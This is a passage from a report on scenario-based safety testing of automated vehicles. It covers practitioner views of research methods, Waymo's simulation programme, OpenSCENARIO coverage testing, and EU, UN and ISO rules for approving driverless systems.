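| How can it reuse safety evidence after software updates? | 3.8 |
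| How can it define scenario-based testing systematically? | 3.4 |
| Which coverage measures can it use? | 3.2 |
| How much coverage is enough for interactive traffic? | 2.8 |

Song and colleagues reviewed research only on the top two questions, and simulator validation narrowly missed selection. With five raters, the gap between 4.4 and 4.2 equals a one-point difference in one person's rating. The engineers may still consider coverage unsolved despite their low ratings for coverage measures, because the question about completeness covers the same problem.

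Song and colleagues selected 17 of 1,389 papers. Sixteen generate critical scenarios, half of them with search or constraints, and only one deals with completeness. None uses covering arrays or a model checker. The literature search covered only end-to-end systems, so the absence of those methods is not evidence that carmakers have rejected them.

The practitioners said they already used techniques similar to subset simulation, which estimates the probability of rare failures, but large numbers of parameters remained a problem. They valued CCTest, a method by Li, Sifakis and colleagues that calculates the hardest merge that is still safe, because differences between driving systems show most clearly near that limit. They also liked EpiTESTER, a genetic algorithm that temporarily fixes the less important parameters, and thought it could help them manage a growing scenario database.

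They had several reasons for setting other methods aside:

- **Infrastructure.** Many of the company's scenarios are recordings that engineers cannot freely modify, which rules out large-scale fuzzing for now.
- **Realism.** The practitioners doubted that changes to individual camera pixels correspond to anything a real camera would record. They had similar doubts about two reinforcement-learning tools that search for violated requirements.
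- **Complexity.** One method combines a vision-language model, a trajectory generator and a video generator. The practitioners found it promising but expected that connecting it to their existing tools would take a lot of work.
- **Priorities.** They considered deadlocks between several autonomous vehicles less urgent than collisions.

These are opinions that people at one company formed after hearing presentations. Nobody ran the methods on the company's own driving system. The practitioners asked for a common framework for comparing methods, which researchers have not yet provided.

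### Waymo's simulations

Waymo has published more about its testing than most operators. Its 2017 safety report, *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving*, described up to 25,000 virtual cars driving as many as eight million miles a day. Engineers took situations from real drives, such as a left turn at a flashing yellow arrow, and created thousands of versions by varying the speed of oncoming cars and the timing of the lights. Waymo called this fuzzing. It would count as search-based testing only if the results of earlier runs guided the choice of later ones, and the report does not specify whether they did.

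*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes a later Waymo programme that focuses on conflicts started by another road user. The scenarios come from human crash data, Waymo's own driving and testing, and experts' knowledge of the product and its ODD. All the tests run in simulation, using sensor data that is either recorded on a track or public road or generated artificially.

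Waymo compares its system's collisions and risk of serious injury with those of a simulated human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. This makes it less likely that a safe system will be rejected, since an unavoidable crash counts against both drivers. In a related study of reconstructed fatal crashes in Arizona, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo found that the simulated human driver would have avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's system 75%.

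Outsiders cannot repeat these tests because the driving software, the simulator and the full scenario database are private. Kusano and colleagues write that the database converges to a representative set for a given ODD as Waymo adds scenarios. But a database can also stop growing because its sources keep supplying the same kinds of conflict, and outsiders cannot tell which has happened. The driverless mileage described in the opening section is better evidence of the overall result, but it does not show which simulated tests contributed to that result.

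### Coverage-driven testing with OpenSCENARIO

OpenSCENARIO DSL, the language that RoadLogic reads, lets engineers specify what should happen in a scenario and what they want the tests to cover. ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, released it in 2022 as OpenSCENARIO 2.0. The older XML version, which Klück and colleagues used, mainly describes concrete scenarios.

The method comes from chip design. An engineer writes an abstract scenario and lists the quantities to track. For a cut-in, these might be the gap when car B enters the lane, from 5 to 60 metres in steps of 5, and the closing speed, from 0 to 10 m/s in steps of 2. The 11 gap intervals and 5 speed intervals give 55 combinations. A tool picks random values that satisfy the scenario's constraints, runs the scenarios, and records which combinations occurred. The engineer then directs further runs towards the combinations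 that have not occurred.

If the tool measures the finished run, a test counts only for the situation it produced, unlike in t-way coverage. A single run is enough to cover a combination, as in a feature map.

Mühlenstädt and Bause write that coverage arguments mostly treat factors one at a time, or at most two or three together. This is roughly the strength of a pairwise or three-way test suite, but such a suite guarantees that every pair or triple is covered, and engineers who choose which factors to combine do not get that guarantee.

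Foretellix, whose own scenario language was a starting point for the standard, sells tools for this kind of testing. It advertises that they can produce very many variants from one description and uncover unknown hazards. Independent evidence is much narrower. The RoadLogic experiment did not measure how many faults its runs revealed. The York experiments did, but they used a different tool and found little or no advantage from higher coverage.

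### What EU law requires

In the EU, a new vehicle model needs type approval, an official certificate that it meets the safety rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the conditions for driverless vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and for automated parking systems.

The regulation contains a minimum set of scenarios and requires manufacturers to generate others that cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations in the ODD. They can use expert knowledge or recorded data, and they must document their method. An appendix pairs objects with events, such as a cyclist riding in the lane or a lead vehicle braking. These pairs resemble the start of an input model, but the regulation does not specify an interaction strength t. Manufacturers are also free to use search, and the parameter values for critical scenarios should not be limited to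 those already found in databases.

For cut-ins, the regulation defines which collisions the vehicle must avoid. The requirement applies if the TTC at the moment of the cut-in is above

v_rel / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v_rel is the closing speed, β the maximum deceleration, ρ the time needed to start emergency braking, and τ the time needed to reach full deceleration. For vehicles whose passengers are seated and belted, β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds.

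In the concrete cut-in from the opening section, the closing speed is 8 m/s and the TTC is 3 seconds. This is above the limit of 8/12 + 0.25 = 0.92 seconds, so the ego vehicle must avoid a crash. In the extreme case from the same ranges, with a closing speed of 13 m/s and a gap of 5 metres, a crash would not break the rule because the TTC is 0.38 seconds and the limit is 1.33 seconds. The rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

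A search-based tool could use this limit to discard crashes that the law does not require the vehicle to avoid. A test oracle that counts every collision as a failure would also be too strict when a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, because the regulation only requires the vehicle to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

The approval authority chooses combinations of test parameters, which must give "sufficient test coverage", but the regulation does not specify a percentage. Assessors may set minimum coverage thresholds when they review the manufacturer's results.

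The regulation also suggests an overall target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, while allowing other measures. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this target through test driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred cars driving day and night.

Manufacturers may use simulation if they show that it is credible. They must define where their models are valid, compare the results with physical tests, and justify the remaining error. For models with random behaviour, they must also measure the variance and be able to reproduce a run exactly. The simulators that gave inconsistent verdicts in the flakiness experiments would need work to meet the requirement for exact reproduction.

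The scenarios used to validate the simulator must also be enough to show that it will perform the same way in other scenarios. This requirement is harder to satisfy because it again involves inferring from tested cases to untested ones.

Simulation alone is not enough for approval. The authority must also carry out or witness physical tests, including cut-ins and pedestrian crossings where the ODD includes them. It reviews the manufacturer's safety concept and the argument behind it, and audits the company's safety management. This documentation serves a similar purpose to a safety case, though the regulation does not use that term.

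*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, an amendment of March 2026, made it possible to approve vehicles with automated valet parking in unlimited numbers. Other driverless uses remained limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The amendment caps parking speed at 30 km/h and adds test scenarios. In one of them, testers place the smallest road user that the system can detect at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or near the top of a ramp.

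The parking rules replace the cut-in formula with a duty to avoid colliding with anything in the vehicle's path in the direction of driving. This is a reasonable aim at parking speed, and a manufacturer can lower the speed further to meet it. But someone can still step out too close for any vehicle to stop, which the general cut-in rule would have allowed for.

### The UN rules adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted its first global rules for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules include a UN Regulation for countries that recognise one another's type approvals. They also include a Global Technical Regulation under a separate agreement that covers the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

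Neither text was binding on manufacturers in December 2026. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to the UN Regulation, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. It will be blocked if more than a fifth of those countries object. The Global Technical Regulation takes effect only through national law. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country is expected to start adopting all or part of it, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

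Both texts require a safety case, which consists of claims about the system's safety, arguments for them and supporting evidence. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a type-approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case, depending on the agreement. The evidence is to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system and meet credibility criteria for their virtual testing tools.

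The drafters chose not to set a single pass mark. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe the rules as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict test methods. Manufacturers can therefore use either model-based or search-based testing, but the outcome depends on how well an assessor can judge an argument about coverage.

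Assessors can run their own tests to check the safety case. Under an EU proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they would choose scenarios based on the system's function, its ODD and the claims in the safety case, and could run the tests in simulation if the tools are suitable. Guidance on what evidence to provide is still in preparation and may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

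### The ISO 34500 series

The ISO 34500 standards cover test scenarios. ISO 34501 defines terms, ISO 34502 sets out a process for evaluating safety with scenarios, ISO 34503 explains how to specify an ODD, and ISO 34504 covers how to categorize scenarios. ISO 34505 covers evaluating scenarios and generating test cases from them. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

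ISO 34502 applies to controlled-access highways. It groups critical scenarios by whether other traffic, perception problems or vehicle control problems disturb the driving system. For traffic scenarios, engineers systematically combine the type of road section, the ego vehicle's manoeuvre and the movements of surrounding vehicles. This resembles model-based testing, although the parameter values within each scenario can come from recorded data or a search.

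The table compares the three sets of rules.

| | Scenario coverage | Simulator credibility | Safety case | Preferred way to generate scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU 2022/1426 | "Sufficient", with no fixed percentage | Required if the manufacturer relies on simulation | Safety concept and supporting argument | None; expert knowledge or data |
| UN rules of 2026 | Part of the safety argument, with no single pass mark | Required for virtual testing tools | Required | No single algorithm; starts from the ODD |
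| ISO 34502 | Systematic coverage of foreseeable critical scenarios | Part of the evaluation process | Can supply evidence for one | Structured categories, with freedom in choosing values |

### Public research programmes

Much of this vocabulary comes from PEGASUS, a German project of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes that ran from 2016 to 2019. It developed a way to test automated driving on highways without billions of test kilometres. Its best-known result is a model that describes a traffic situation in six layers, from road geometry to weather and digital information. Engineers use the layers to define logical scenarios, then test concrete versions in simulation, on a track and on the road.

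Two successor projects continued the unfinished work. VVM extended the method to city junctions, where many more kinds of road user meet, and SET Level worked on simulation tools and ways of connecting them.

Organisations keep scenarios in separate databases, a problem that SUNRISE, an EU project, worked on from 2022 to 2025. Its main result is a safety assurance framework with a common way to query several databases. Using the framework, a tester can retrieve scenarios that match an ODD, choose concrete values, assign each test to a simulator or a track, and then assess the results and their coverage.

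These projects mainly produced methods, data formats and demonstrations. These help companies and authorities exchange scenarios, but they are not evidence that a company using the full process finds more faults than one using a simpler process. If a shared database lacks a situation, every tester who draws on it will lack that situation too.

### Which parts of the two approaches are in use

Of the model-based elements, structured descriptions of roads, traffic and weather have the clearest place in practice. The EU regulation, ISO 34502 and PEGASUS all start from one. Coverage-driven tools add intervals and combinations, usually of only a few factors. These descriptions are far less formal than the traffic model in VIVAS, and none of the company publications or rules described above calls for a model checker or a complete test suite.

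Search appears more often as a way to work on scenarios a company already has. Waymo varied situations from its own drives, and the carmaker in the review used techniques similar to subset simulation. The practitioners wanted the results to stay close to real traffic, which limits how much a search can change a scenario.

Companies lack public evidence that would help them choose between the two methods. Neither Waymo nor the carmaker has published how many faults each method revealed before release, how many of those faults road testing would have found anyway, or how many hours engineers spent maintaining models and checking failures. Some of this information may be in approval files. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers keep confidential safety analyses on their own premises, where the approval authority can inspect them but researchers and the public cannot.
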